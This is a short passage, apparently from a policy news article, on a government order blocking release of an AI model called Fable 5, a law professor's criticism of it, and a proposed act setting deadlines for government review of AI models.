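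The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said the order against Fable 5 fell well short of that standard, calling it a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts. The American AI Security Act would at least set a deadline and let the developer publish if the government missed it. That would protect developers from an indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could become public because a review was late.
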